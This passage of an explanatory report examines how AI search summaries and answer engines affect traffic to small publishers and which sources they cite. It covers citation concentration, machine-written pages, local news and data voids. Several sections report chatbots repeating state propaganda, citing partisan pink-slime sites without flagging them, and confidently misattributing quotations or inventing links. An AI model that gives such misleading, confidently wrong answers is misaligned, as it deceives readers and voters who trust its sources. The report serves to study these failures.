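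Stronger evidence of cause comes from a two-week field experiment by Agarwal and Sen with 1,000 users. It found that AI Overviews substantially reduced clicks to other sites, according to *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026). *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites what appears to be the same experiment and puts the fall in clicks on ordinary results at 38%. Google's objections to the Pew study may be partly right, but the experiment makes it hard to argue that Overviews have no effect on clicks.

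### Traffic by size of publisher

The clearest comparison of small and large publishers comes from Chartbeat, which measures traffic for thousands of client websites. In March 2026, it gave Axios figures covering the previous two years.

| Publisher size | Daily page views | Change in search referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,000–10,000 | −60% |
| Medium | 10,000–100,000 | −47% |
| Large | More than 100,000 | −22% |

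If a small and a large publisher had started with the same number of search visits, the small one would now have about half as many as the large one. But even the small group includes only sites with at least 1,000 page views a day, so it probably excludes most personal sites and the smallest local papers. The two-year window also starts after September 2023, so it leaves out the first drop in Travel Lemming's traffic.

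Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* adds that total page views across Chartbeat's publishers fell by only 6% between 2024 and 2025. Direct visits, email and apps made up for part of the lost search traffic, and well-known publishers are better placed to attract such visits. Chatbots supplied less than 1% of referrals.

Michigan Public cites estimates from the analytics firm Similarweb that large publishers have lost traffic too, with CNN's site down about 30% in a year and Business Insider and HuffPost down about 40%. Similarweb also examined 67 small publisher sites for Bloomberg and found declines in all four topics it covered, most sharply in travel. Google disputed that analysis too, saying that the sample didn't capture search traffic as a whole.

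### Income

Income figures come only from individual cases. McBride said advertising revenue at Charleston Crafted fell by 65% in the year after its traffic dropped. Mike Hardaker, who runs the outdoor-gear site Mountain Weekly News, grossed $250,000 in 2023 and was relying on a food bank by October 2024. At least three of the sites whose owners Google invited to its headquarters have shut down.

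The travel blog The Planet D used to get 90% of its traffic from Google. That traffic halved in the first months after AI Overviews launched, and eventually fell by 90%. Revenue fell almost as far, and the owners laid off staff and stopped updating the blog. They now focus on YouTube, which Google also owns. Their case fits the launch of Overviews better than McBride's does, but the decline also came soon after the same series of ranking updates.

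These owners spoke to reporters because they had been hurt, so their losses can't be taken as typical of small sites. They do show that losing clicks can end first-hand work, because someone has to pay for the trip to the beach or the weeks of air-purifier tests. The Osierford resident wrote without pay and may do so again, but the local paper has to pay the reporter who walked Weir Lane.

### How much to blame on each cause

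Machine-written pages can directly explain little of the collapse in travel traffic. In Graphite's sample, the detector classified 6.5% of the ranked travel articles as AI-written with high confidence. Such articles could have taken 90% of small travel blogs' places in search results only if the blogs had held just about 7% of all places to begin with and nearly every machine-written article had displaced a small blog's page.

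AI Overviews also accounted for only a modest share of the loss at first. If they caused the whole gap that Chapekis and colleagues measured, Google sent out about 8% fewer clicks in March 2025 than it would have without them (18% of searches, with 47% fewer clicks on each). Chartbeat's publishers lost 34% of their page views from Google Search between December 2024 and December 2025. For Overviews alone to explain that, they would have had to appear on about 73% of searches by the end of the year, even if they had appeared on none at the start. They may have been more common on the searches that publishers depend on, or have deterred more clicks as they improved, but ranking changes and people's move to chatbots probably contributed too.

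Ranking changes are the best explanation for the sudden losses of 2023 and early 2024, because those losses began during Google's updates and mostly before Overviews. Ranking changes may also account for part of the gap between small and large publishers since then, but nobody has separated their effect from the advantage of a familiar name. People who search for a newspaper by name will probably click through to it whether or not there is a summary. Overviews also send most of their referrals to large sites such as Wikipedia and TripAdvisor, according to data from the firm BrightEdge cited by Bloomberg.

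Synthetic text may have done more harm indirectly. Some of the owners Bloomberg interviewed blame changes that Google made partly to remove AI-generated spam from its results. If those changes also demoted independent sites that resemble spam, then machine-written pages reduced visits to those sites without outranking them.

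## Which sources do AI answer engines cite?

A small site that has lost its place in Google's search results may still reach readers through a citation in an AI answer. Several audits suggest that answer engines cite less popular sites than those Google ranks. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) found that 89% of the sites in Google's ordinary results were among the million most visited, compared with 81% to 86% of the sites that five AI systems cited. But *The Popular Get More Popular* (Monaco, Lenti and Pierri, 2026) found that AI systems mentioned and cited the most popular fifth of brands 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand.

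These results can both be true, even though they seem to conflict. Kirsten and colleagues compared AI systems with Google. Monaco and colleagues compared popular brands with less popular ones within the AI systems' answers, and didn't test ordinary search.

### How far down the web the engines reach

Two other studies made the same kind of comparison as Kirsten and colleagues. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested two of Google's AI products against its links. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested six AI engines against Google and Bing. All three studies used Tranco, a public ranking of websites in which rank 1 is the most popular.

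| Audit | Queries | Systems | Measure of popularity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirsten and colleagues | 4,706, on general topics, politics, science, products and current trends | Google's links; AI Overviews, Gemini, two versions of GPT-4o, Perplexity's Sonar | Tranco rank | Sites in the top million: 89% for Google, 81–86% for the AI systems |
| Grossman and colleagues | 11,500, of which 7,439 produced sources in all three systems | Google's links; AI Overviews, Gemini | Tranco rank | First-placed sources from the top 1,000 sites: 52.7% for Google, 40.0% for AI Overviews, 32.6% for Gemini |
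| Zhang and colleagues | 55,936, mostly trending keywords and related questions | Google, Bing; ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Grok, Copilot, Google's AI Mode | Tranco rank | Median rank: 746 for Google, 2,412 for Bing, 713 to 3,912 for the AI engines |
| Monaco and colleagues | 80 Italian shopping questions, repeated to give 19,200 answers | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Sonar | Google searches for the brand's name in Italy | Top fifth of 1,176 brands: 1.4–2.8 times the average |

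In Kirsten and colleagues' figures, sites outside the top million made up 11% of Google's results and 14% to 19% of the AI systems' citations. A bigger share doesn't always mean more citations, because the systems show different numbers of links. Google showed ten links per query, so its 11% comes to about 1.1 links to such sites. GPT-4o Search cited about four pages per query, so its 14% comes to about 0.6. Sonar cited about 14 pages, so its 16% comes to about 2.2. A version of GPT-4o that decides when to search had the highest share, 19%, but it cited about one page for every four queries.

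The sites this version cited from the top million were fairly popular, with a median rank of 1,124, compared with 2,352 for Google. But the 1,000 most popular sites made up 35% of all the sites it cited, slightly less than Google's 38%. Grossman and colleagues found that Google's AI products were also less likely than its links to use popular sites. The difference was largest for sites ranked between 1,000 and 10,000, which have many visitors but often aren't widely known.

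The share of popular sites differs between AI Overviews and Google's links mostly at the top of the list. Across all positions, the 1,000 most popular sites supplied 37.8% of the sources in Google's links, 36.5% of those in AI Overviews and 27.9% of Gemini's. The gap between Google's links and AI Overviews is 1.3 points overall but 12.7 points in first position. The top positions matter most to a small site because an Overview shows three sources until the user asks for more.

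Zhang and colleagues conclude that every AI engine except ChatGPT returned less popular sites than conventional search. Their medians support this for Google but not for Bing. Perplexity (median rank 1,362) and AI Mode (1,809) returned more popular sites than Bing (2,412), as did ChatGPT (713). Only Grok, Gemini and Copilot returned less popular sites than both Google and Bing.

The AI engines also cited many sites that the conventional engines didn't show. Of all the domains that Zhang and colleagues collected, 37% appeared only in AI answers, although six AI engines will find more domains than one or two would. Conventional search engines normally differ from each other too. When Grossman and colleagues ran 100 queries on both Google and Bing, the two sets of results overlapped even less than Google's links had with the sources its AI products cited. A site that ranks badly in Google may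 rank better in Bing, but few people use Bing. Grossman and colleagues cite industry estimates that ChatGPT now receives more queries a day than Bing does, so a citation in ChatGPT could bring a small site more readers.

### Why popular brands still have an advantage

Monaco and colleagues asked questions about insurance, travel, sport, and fashion and beauty, such as which motorbike insurance to choose. If brands in the top fifth get 1.4 to 2.8 times the average, together they receive roughly 28% to 56% of all mentions or citations, compared with 20% if all brands were treated equally. If ordinary Google search gave the same brands 60%, AI answers would favour popular brands but still give small ones a larger share than Google does. Nobody knows whether this is the case without a test of ordinary search.

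The true advantage may be larger than these figures show, because the sample left out brands that every system mentioned fewer than five times, if at all.

An AI answer engine can also name a popular brand while citing an obscure website. For example, it might recommend a famous running shoe and cite a blog that hardly anyone reads. In 36.2% of the mentions that Monaco and colleagues could check, the brand's name appeared only on pages the brand didn't own.

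Much of popular brands' advantage seems to come from what the models learned in training. A brand with ten times as many Google searches as another got 0.87 more mentions per 100 answers with web search off and 0.89 more with it on. Web search may not reduce the advantage because the models put familiar names into their searches. GPT-5.5's first search, written before it had seen any results, included 45% of the most popular travel brands it mentioned and 7% of the least popular.

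*What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) draws a similar distinction between citing a page and naming a brand. It follows daily answers about US home internet and business software for 90 days. The engines turned a question into new searches each time, ranked pages by how well their meaning matched those searches, and mostly cited the top-ranked pages. Brands could get citations when an engine searched for them, but the engine could also name them from memory. Matching by meaning can help a little-known site if the engine searches for what the site reports.

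Monaco and colleagues also ran an experiment to separate the effect of a brand's name from that of its page content. With web search off, they asked four models to rank five product pages at a time. The same page had an average rank of 3.21 under its real brand and 3.65 under an invented one, where 1 is the best. Rewriting the page in styles meant to attract AI engines improved its average rank by only 0.02. When they put other real brands' names on the page, a better-known brand did no better than a lesser-known one, but even the lesser-known brand beat the invented one, so being known to the model at all seems to matter more than being famous.

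A model is unlikely to recognise the Osierford resident's name. The experiment doesn't show that this would count against the resident's account, because it asked models to rank products, which differs from asking about a flood. Monaco and colleagues say their method could also test news outlets and authors, and they cite earlier work in which a source's name could matter more than its content.

### Little-visited sites and first-hand sources

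None of these popularity measures can identify a first-hand source. The resident's site would be outside Tranco's top million, but so would many content farms. Tranco also ranks whole sites, not individual pages, so a Reddit post by someone who was on Weir Lane that night gets Reddit's high rank. If an engine replaced that post with a machine-written page on an unknown site, an audit would record a move towards less popular sources.

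The types of site that AI answer engines cite give a slight indication of how often their sources are first-hand. Kirsten and colleagues found that the GPT models relied heavily on company websites and encyclopedias, and less on social media and forums. Other systems, including Google's search links, took up to 35% of their sources from social media and forums on some sets of queries. Forums contain many first-hand accounts, while encyclopedia articles are almost always second-hand. Grossman and colleagues found that Google's AI products were less likely than its search links to cite government and educational institutions, which publish many official records. The AI products were more likely to cite Google's own sites, including YouTube, whose videos may or may not be first-hand.

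A company's website is a first-hand source for its prices and policies, even though the company also uses it to sell. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) found that the engines it tested mostly cited media sites and other third-party platforms, and rarely cited companies' official sites directly.

Writing style may also affect which pages AI answer engines cite. Zhang and colleagues compared samples of 10,000 pages and found that those from AI answers were easier to read, by about four US school grades, and had slightly more structured layouts. A preference for such pages could favour a tidy rewrite of council minutes over the minutes themselves. But the comparison doesn't show that readability caused the citations, since the two groups of pages may also differ in subject.

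### How concentrated the citations are

Popularity and concentration are different things. An engine could give half of its citations to one obscure site, or spread them evenly over a thousand famous ones. Auditors usually measure concentration with the Gini index. It is 0 when every cited site gets the same number of citations, and close to 1 when one site out of many gets nearly all of them. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, calculates it from the differences between every pair of sites. With each pair counted once, the formula is:

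$$G=\frac{\text{sum of }|x_i-x_j|\text{ over all pairs of sites}}{U\times T}$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is the number of citations that site *i* receives, *U* is the number of cited sites, and *T* is the total number of citations. Dividing by *U* × *T* keeps the index below 1, however many sites and citations there are.

A higher Gini index can mean that more small sites have started to receive citations, because the index leaves out every site that the engine never cites. Suppose an engine cites only two sites, ten times each. The index is 0. If the engine also cites eight small sites once each, the differences between pairs of sites add up to 144, and dividing by 10 × 28 = 280 gives an index of 0.51. The index has risen even though the two big sites' share of citations has fallen from 100% to 71%.

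Allaham and Diakopoulos used the index in their audit of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They put 712 English questions to each engine through its public website: 280 about the environment, 257 about health and 175 about politics. The questions came from collections of real users' queries, and the researchers removed those specific to countries other than the United States. The answers cited 26,266 different pages on 7,675 domains.

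For the four engines together, the Gini index was 0.68. The 25 most cited domains received 23.8% of all citations. About 4,500 domains, or 59.1% of the total, were cited only once, and together they received about 14% of citations.

Wikipedia came first with 3.6% of citations, followed by PubMed Central, the US government's archive of medical papers, with 3.3%. The top 25 also included Reddit, several scientific publishers, NASA and the US Environmental Protection Agency, but only two news outlets, the Guardian and PBS. This concentration partly helps first-hand sources, since scientific papers report experiments first-hand and agencies may publish their own measurements. But these are large institutions, so their success is weak evidence of whether a personal site will be cited.

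Ordinary search results, like AI answers, have a long tail of sites that rarely appear. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* compares the sites that Overviews cited over 40 days with those on the first page of ordinary results. Of the sites cited in Overviews, 56.2% appeared exactly once, compared with 52.5% of those in ordinary results.

News citations are more concentrated, at least in OpenAI's models. Yang analysed 366,087 citations from real conversations with 12 models in spring 2025, and 9% of them went to news outlets. The table shows how those news citations were distributed.

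| Provider | Outlets cited | Share of the top 20 outlets | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 707 | 67.3% | 0.83 |
| Google | 881 | 31.9% | 0.69 |
| Perplexity | 1,430 | 28.5% | 0.77 |

Perplexity's top 20 outlets had a smaller share of citations than Google's, but Perplexity's Gini index was higher. Yang's explanation, as in the example above, is that Perplexity cited many more outlets, including many that it cited only once or twice. Perplexity's wider range is probably more useful to a small newspaper than Google's lower index.

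Reuters received 22.8% of OpenAI's news citations and the Associated Press 12.2%. Both agencies send reporters to events, so many of those citations may lead to original reporting. But these two organisations received over a third of the citations, which leaves fewer for other first-hand sources. Yang found no significant link between which answers users preferred and the quality or political leaning of the news outlets cited, so users may put little pressure on engine developers to choose different sources.

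Zhang and colleagues found that all six AI engines had lower Gini indexes than Google and Bing. This may be partly because the AI engines cite fewer pages, averaging 4.3 per answer compared with 10.3 for the conventional engines, so a site has fewer chances to recur. A single answer that cites ten different sites, for example, has an index of 0. The 0.68 in Allaham and Diakopoulos also can't be compared directly with Yang's figures, because the two studies used different numbers and types of questions.

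Comparisons within one study are safer. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) reports an index of 0.895 for the AI summaries of Baidu, the Chinese search company, compared with 0.500 for Google's in Chinese and 0.462 in English. The leading site accounted for 27.1% of Baidu's sources, compared with 6.6% of Google's in Chinese and 5.5% in English. Short lists can't explain the gap, because the number of sources per summary was fairly similar, at 15.0 for Baidu, 18.6 for Google in Chinese and 16.7 for Google in English. Concentration depends heavily on how a company builds its engine.

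### How many cited pages are machine-written

Allaham and Diakopoulos could extract the text of 19,154 of the 26,266 cited pages, or 72.9%. The rest included PDFs, videos and pages that were no longer online. The detector Pangram classified 3,056 of the extracted pages, about 16%, as AI-generated.

Machine-written pages made up 7.3% of all the pages ChatGPT cited (765 of 10,453), 9.4% for Perplexity, 14.7% for Gemini and 27.8% for Copilot. For the four engines together, the share was 11.6%, which is lower than the 16% above because it includes cited pages that weren't readable. If ChatGPT's pages were readable as often as the other engines' pages, about 10% of its readable pages were machine-written.

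All these shares may be too low. If Pangram missed three in ten machine-written pages, as it may have done in the researchers' own test, about 23% of all readable pages would be machine-written.

Nearly all the machine-written pages were on domains outside the 25 most cited. Pangram flagged all 41 pages from a site called Biology Insights, and all 28 from Factually, which describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool". It also flagged 61 of the 520 Reddit pages, but only 15 of the 1,180 Wikipedia pages.

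Copilot spread its citations most widely of the four engines (Gini index 0.49) and cited the highest share of machine-written pages, while ChatGPT concentrated its citations most (0.65) and cited the lowest share. Four engines are too few to establish a rule, but they show that citing a wider range of sites doesn't necessarily bring in more first-hand accounts. Lesser-known sites include content farms as well as personal sites.

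Druck and Smith found a far higher share for ChatGPT, classing 38.9% of the pages it cited in January 2026 as AI-generated, and 42.7% in June. The type of question probably explains much of the gap. Their questions included many requests to compare products, places or companies, and for these the June share was 45.8%, compared with 27.5% for questions asking for advice. Companies have more commercial reason to mass-produce pages about the best product of some kind than pages about how a law works. The studies also differed in how they selected and checked pages, so the remaining gap doesn't show how quickly ChatGPT's sources are changing.

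It is also unclear whether answer engines cite more machine-written text than ordinary search shows. Graphite classified 14% of articles in Google's results as machine-written, close to the 16% in the audit of AI engines. But the two studies used different queries and detectors, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

### When both an original and a rewrite exist

These audits don't show how often an engine cites the original when it could have cited a rewrite. To find out, researchers would have to know which page recorded a fact first, but the audits sort pages by the popularity or type of their site, or by whether a machine seems to have written them. A human journalist's summary of the Osierford resident's account would pass all those checks, even though it isn't the first-hand source for the time.

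Journalists have documented cases of AI answer engines citing copies or rewrites of an article instead of the original. *How ChatGPT Misrepresents Publisher Content*, published in Columbia Journalism Review, reports that ChatGPT linked to a plagiarised copy of a New York Times article. When asked for the source of a quotation from MIT Technology Review, ChatGPT cited another website that had republished the article with permission. MIT Technology Review's editor, Mat Honan, had also seen ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google cite rewritten versions of a story instead of the original reporting. The Tow Center later found that licensing deals with publishers didn't guarantee accurate citations. These cases don't show how common the problem is.

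*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) recorded how often chatbots cited the BBC as the original source for their answers over 14 days. Grok 4 did so 28.5% of the time, GPT-5 did so 0.2% of the time, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did. Most of the models relied on secondary sources when they answered correctly. But the BBC restricts AI crawlers, so the low rates may show that companies complied with its restrictions. The rates can't show which source an engine would cite if it had access to both the BBC's version and a secondary one.

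A direct test could start with several hundred facts that researchers can trace to their first publication, such as a resident's observation, a reporter's interview or a club's rainfall reading. For each fact, they would collect the original page and the later pages that took the fact from it. They would keep only facts whose original page the engine can open, so that they don't mistake a publisher's block on crawlers for the engine's preference.

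They would then ask each engine a broad question, such as what happened in the Osierford flood, and a specific one, such as when water came up through the culvert on Weir Lane. They would need to repeat each question several times because the sources can change. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries after two months, only 18% of the pages in AI Overviews were the same, compared with 45% in Google's links. They would also run the questions through ordinary search on the same days to provide the baseline that the brand audit lacks.

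The main result would be:

$$\text{original's citation rate}=\frac{\text{answers that cite the original}}{\text{answers that cite the original or a later version}}$$

The rate at which an engine cites original pages needs a benchmark, because an original with many rewrites has more competition. Suppose an answer cites four of the 22 pages about the Osierford flood. If the engine chose them at random, it would include the resident's original page 18% of the time. A rate of 5% would show that the engine cites originals less often than chance, and a rate of 40% would show that it cites them more often. With 500 independent cases, the margin of error around 18% would be about three percentage points.

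The researchers should also record whether the answer contains the original's distinctive detail and whether it names the witness. An engine might cite the resident's page for the heavy rain but leave out the culvert, or report the culvert but cite a rewrite.

A second experiment could look for the cause. Volunteers would publish genuine observations on new websites, and the researchers would publish a rewrite of each on another new website at the same time. With similar sites and no difference in links, any gap in citations would have to come from the text. In half the cases, the researchers could then put the rewrite on an established site instead. If the original lost citations only in those cases, the site's standing would be the likely cause, and changing how the engine scores the text wouldn't solve the problem.

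## How do local reporting and local records fare in AI answers?

The best sources for a question about one town are often the council's records and the local paper's reports. The council does well in ChatGPT's answers to such questions, but the local paper does badly. This evidence comes from Searchable, a company that specialises in visibility in AI search. It has an interest in the finding, because publishers worried about their visibility in ChatGPT are potential customers.

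Waugh (2026), in *AI answer engines bypass local news outlets going straight to official sources*, describes the test for the trade paper Press Gazette. Searchable asked ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini, and Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews 20 questions about each of 100 UK towns and cities. The questions covered crime, planning, housing, roads, council decisions, sport and events, and where to find local news. That makes 10,000 combinations of question, place and tool. The company reports 30,000 prompts, so it probably asked each tool every question three times. The answers contained 244,725 citations, about eight per prompt, to 10,000 websites.

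ChatGPT used council or government sources for 81.3% of questions and local news for 0.9%. Police websites appeared in 95.9% of answers to crime questions. Wales Online was the only local title among the 20 news sources ChatGPT cited most, ranking 18th behind several national titles, Wikipedia and Facebook.

Waugh also reports that, on local queries, ChatGPT cites local papers at a rate of 21.2% and national papers at 18.8%. These figures must have a different base from the 0.9%, which may count only the main source behind each answer, or only questions about councils. The 0.9% therefore doesn't mean that local papers are missing from 99% of answers. The near-tie with national papers is easier to interpret. It is also worse for local reporting, because national papers seldom send anyone to a town's planning committee, so their accounts of its meetings are often second-hand.

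Part of the preference for official pages may come from how ChatGPT searches. A search practitioner writing in Search Engine Journal found that it restricts some searches to particular sites or types of site. GPT-5.4 Thinking ran ten or more searches for a single prompt, including several restricted ones. In one batch of about 20 legal prompts, every answer cited only .gov pages. This was one person's small test of models that are no longer the newest, but it suggests that restricted searches give official records an advantage. In a search of only the council's site, the council's minutes compete just with its other pages, while the Osierford paper's report on the flood has to compete with twenty rewrites.

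Google's AI products may not favor government sites. Grossman and colleagues' audit found that these products cited such sites less often than Google's ordinary search results linked to them.

### When the record is enough, and when a reader needs the reporter

For many local questions, the council is the right source. When a planning committee rules on a block of flats, the minutes record the vote, the date and the exact conditions, and a newspaper's summary can only lose detail. Official sources are also the right ones for road closures and for river levels, which come from official gauges. Some of the 81.3% therefore reflects sensible choices, but nobody can tell how much without knowing which questions the official pages could fully answer.

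But a council is an interested party when the question is whether it did its job. In Osierford, the council's maintenance log would be the best source for when a crew last cleared the culvert on Weir Lane. If the council said that exceptional rain overwhelmed the drains, it would have a stake in that explanation because it is responsible for them. A reporter can compare the log with the resident's account, notice that the log has no entry for eighteen months, and ask the engineer why. The council is unlikely to publish that comparison on its website.

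Official websites also mix records with publicity. Waugh describes ChatGPT as favouring updates that come directly from councils, but an update may be a set of minutes or a press officer's account of a successful consultation, and a count by website doesn't distinguish between them. Police websites are similar. A force knows first-hand whom it arrested and when, but it also chooses which incidents to publicise, and its website is unlikely to include residents' complaints about the police.

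Having reporters at the scene doesn't guarantee visibility, even in ordinary search. The Manchester Evening News had 28 journalists in the newsroom and at the scene when an attacker struck Heaton Park Synagogue in 2025. Its editor, Sarah Lester, said its coverage appeared on page eight of Google (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Manchester Evening News editor says Google AI summaries hurt local journalism*). Lester was arguing that Google and the BBC are squeezing local publishers, so she had an interest in the claim, and it concerns only one story. News organisations everywhere covered that story, which is unusual for local reporting. More often, a local question has almost no coverage.

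### Data voids

A data void is a query that few or no good pages can answer. A retriever ranks whatever pages it has, so the top result for such a query may be a page that would rank 200th for a better-covered one. In *AI and Data Voids*, Sadeghi (2025) credits the term to Microsoft researchers and explains that these queries invite abuse because a handful of pages can determine the answer. Sadeghi is an editor at NewsGuard, which rates news sites and sells AI companies a product for tracking false claims and the sites that spread them.

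A void can help an honest small source. The Straits Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) describes how Dustin Lloyd, a candidate for Missouri's state legislature, found that chatbots gave only basic facts about him and missed his focus on small businesses. He published a question-and-answer page on his campaign website, and the chatbots later connected his personal history with his small-business policies. A candidate is a first-hand source on their own aims, though not on their merits. The Osierford resident's page might benefit in the same way on a narrow question about the culvert, if the search engine has found the page.

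People who invent stories can also exploit a lack of sources. In January 2025, Russian state media claimed that a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen had died in a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih. Denmark's military said no such instructor existed. Online, the name had previously referred to an obscure nineteenth-century immigrant to America, so a search for it would have turned up little to contradict the story, and several chatbots repeated it as fact. When NewsGuard asked chatbots about the Bucha massacre, which news outlets had covered in many languages, all but DeepSeek's correctly blamed Russia.

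Fake local newspapers are useful for spreading disinformation because readers expect a local paper to be small and unfamiliar. John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff living in Moscow, ran a network of such sites, with names like the "Boston Times" and the "Flagstaff Post". In June 2024, NewsGuard tested chatbots on stories from the network, and the chatbots repeated them in about a third of their responses (Sadeghi, 2024).

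Chatbots that block propaganda sites stop citing them but may still repeat their claims. By May 2025, some chatbots had stopped citing one Russian network but still repeated its stories and cited other propaganda sites. A search can return a better page only if someone has published one.

Chatbots aren't necessarily worse than ordinary search here. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a joint test with NewsGuard, chatbots failed less often than search engines, even though the test judged them more strictly. A chatbot failed if, for example, it repeated a false story or left a false premise unchallenged, while a search engine failed only if all the relevant links on its first page offered false information. However, the chatbots' answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as the search results did.

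### False local news in election answers

Domestic operators have used the method for longer. Journalists call their sites "pink slime", a term for sites built to earn cheap advertising income or to spread political misinformation. One network, Metric Media, created an estimated 1,200 supposedly local sites, according to Interlochen Public Radio (2026). Language models have made such sites much easier to produce.

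Three news and ratings organisations tested chatbots before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports the results of NewsGuard's audit, which appeared in Politico. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026) reports the results of a test by NPR, the US public radio network. Werdmuller's *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (2026) reports The Washington Post's figures.

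| Test | Sites counted | Share of answers citing them |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, September 2026 | Twelve partisan sites resembling local news | ChatGPT 70.8%, Copilot 54.2%, Perplexity 54.2%, Claude 50%, Gemini 41.7%, Meta AI 37.5%, Grok 29.2% |
| NPR, October 2026 | A network of 37 sites promoting mostly Democratic candidates | ChatGPT 51%, Gemini 0% |
| Washington Post, October 2026 | The Ballot Brief, an election guide that one man built with AI | Copilot 75%, ChatGPT 22% |

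Of 168 answers from the seven chatbots NewsGuard tested, 81 (48.2%) cited at least one of the partisan sites. In 7.7% of answers, one of these sites was the only source named in the text. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the left-leaning networks had published much more often during the period.

The 48.2% applies to NewsGuard's prompts, which involved these particular sites, and not to election questions in general. Each chatbot gave only 24 answers, so the four-answer gap between ChatGPT and Copilot could be chance. NewsGuard also sells a browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. None of this weakens its most telling result, that only one of the 168 answers identified a cited site as partisan.

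NPR's test shows how quickly AI answers can start citing a new site. Someone set up all 37 sites on 15 September 2026, registering all but one within eight minutes. NPR put its 37 questions to ChatGPT on 22 and 23 October, and 19 of the answers cited sites in the network. One answer said that the Democrat Sean McCann had the most detailed published plan on affordability in a Michigan House race. It cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, a site with 16 stories, all of them about McCann. NPR couldn't find out who ran the sites. McCann did not respond to its questions, and another of the promoted candidates denied any involvement.

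A site with hardly any history can win citations in ChatGPT within about five weeks. The operators had prepared their sites for this by expressly allowing AI crawlers, formatting many articles as questions and answers, and listing their articles in a plain-text file for AI systems. They had also chosen subjects with little competition. When NPR asked ChatGPT about five Michigan city council candidates covered by one of the sites, it cited that site every time. Fewer people write about a council seat than about a seat in Congress, so this fits the idea of a data void, although five questions are too few to establish it.

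NPR asked each question only once, and chatbots' answers vary. But after telling OpenAI about the sites, NPR asked one question five more times, and ChatGPT cited the Beacon in every answer. Gemini never cited the network and declined to answer seven questions. Google's search results didn't show the sites on the first page either, though in early October at least one had ranked there above the election reference site Ballotpedia. Google said it had detected a policy violation and acted on it. The sites may therefore have been missing from Google's results more because of that action than because of its ranking.

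Readers are unlikely to discover the problem themselves. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links, according to Reeves (2026), *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*. Even a reader who opened the Kalamazoo Beacon would have found a site that described itself as reporting on southwest Michigan.

A local reporter in Alaska supplied what chatbots left out about two new publications covering the state's Senate race. The Juneau Independent found that American Independent Media was behind the Alaska Independent and that One Nation, a group aligned with the Republicans, was behind the Alaska Navigator. Part of the evidence was the registration data for a web address. Without the reporter's work, a voter would have had to know that this record existed and mattered. The Juneau Independent also had to explain that it had nothing to do with the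 similarly named Alaska Independent. Chatbots can also confuse publications. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that in NewsGuard's 2025 audit, they sometimes mistook long-established publications for Russian lookalikes.

### Credit for the original publisher

Even when an engine uses a real paper's reporting, it may credit someone else. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University first tested this on ChatGPT in 2024. Its researchers gave the chatbot 200 quotations from 20 publications and asked where each came from. Columbia Journalism Review reported that ChatGPT was partly or wholly wrong 153 times, and that only seven of its responses indicated it couldn't answer. Forty of the quotations came from publishers that had blocked ChatGPT's search crawler, so it should have responded that it couldn't answer those.

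*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, in Columbia Journalism Review, describes the larger test of March 2025, which covered eight AI search tools. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article, and asked it to identify the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. The tools rarely declined to answer, and some invented links. Paid versions gave confidently wrong answers more often than free ones. Several tools also appeared to ignore publishers' instructions to crawlers.

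The researchers chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among its first three results. Exact quotations are among the easiest things for a word-matching search to find, so obscurity is unlikely to explain these failures. The test also differs from everyday use because people rarely ask a chatbot to identify a quotation. A tool that fails at this might still credit the right newspaper when someone asks about a flood.

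Later studies, such as Bridgman and Owen's audit of Canadian news, have changed the task instead of repeating it. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* concludes that chatbots cite copies "in preference to the originals". The Tow Center's tests show chatbots citing copies, but they don't show that the chatbots could have opened the originals.

### Licences and blocks

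Many publishers block AI companies' crawlers. *ChatGPT draws more on GB News, Al Jazeera, and Marie Claire* (2026), by the British think tank IPPR, suggests how much this affects which sources appear in AI answers. IPPR put 100 news queries to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google, and analysed more than 2,500 links. The BBC, which has tried to block AI companies, appeared in none of ChatGPT's or Gemini's answers. Perplexity used it in 36% of its answers, although the BBC had threatened to sue the company for using its content without permission. Google produced an AI Overview for 61 of the queries and used the BBC in 52.5% of those.

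The Guardian, which has a licensing deal with OpenAI, appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers, compared with 4% for the Telegraph. The deal may well have helped, but it can't fully explain the gap, because the Guardian also led in Gemini, at 53%. The Guardian's website is also free to read, while most of the Telegraph's is not. The smallest figures mean little because they rest on so few answers. IPPR's headline comparison of GB News with the BBC, for example, is between three answers out of 100 and none. IPPR also has a stake in showing that the present arrangements are arbitrary, because it campaigns for AI companies to pay publishers through collective licences.

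A writer at Poynter (2024), a journalism institute, found a similar pattern in local news after asking ChatGPT about Florida politics and elections on 1 November 2024. Of the first 100 links, 68 led to newsrooms with OpenAI deals. The Tampa Bay Times, which Poynter owns, and the Miami Herald had no deal. Two other Florida papers were suing OpenAI, and ChatGPT cited the legal proceedings when it declined to quote one of them. This was one person's test on one day, and the companies that sign deals tend to be large ones that an engine might favour even without a deal.

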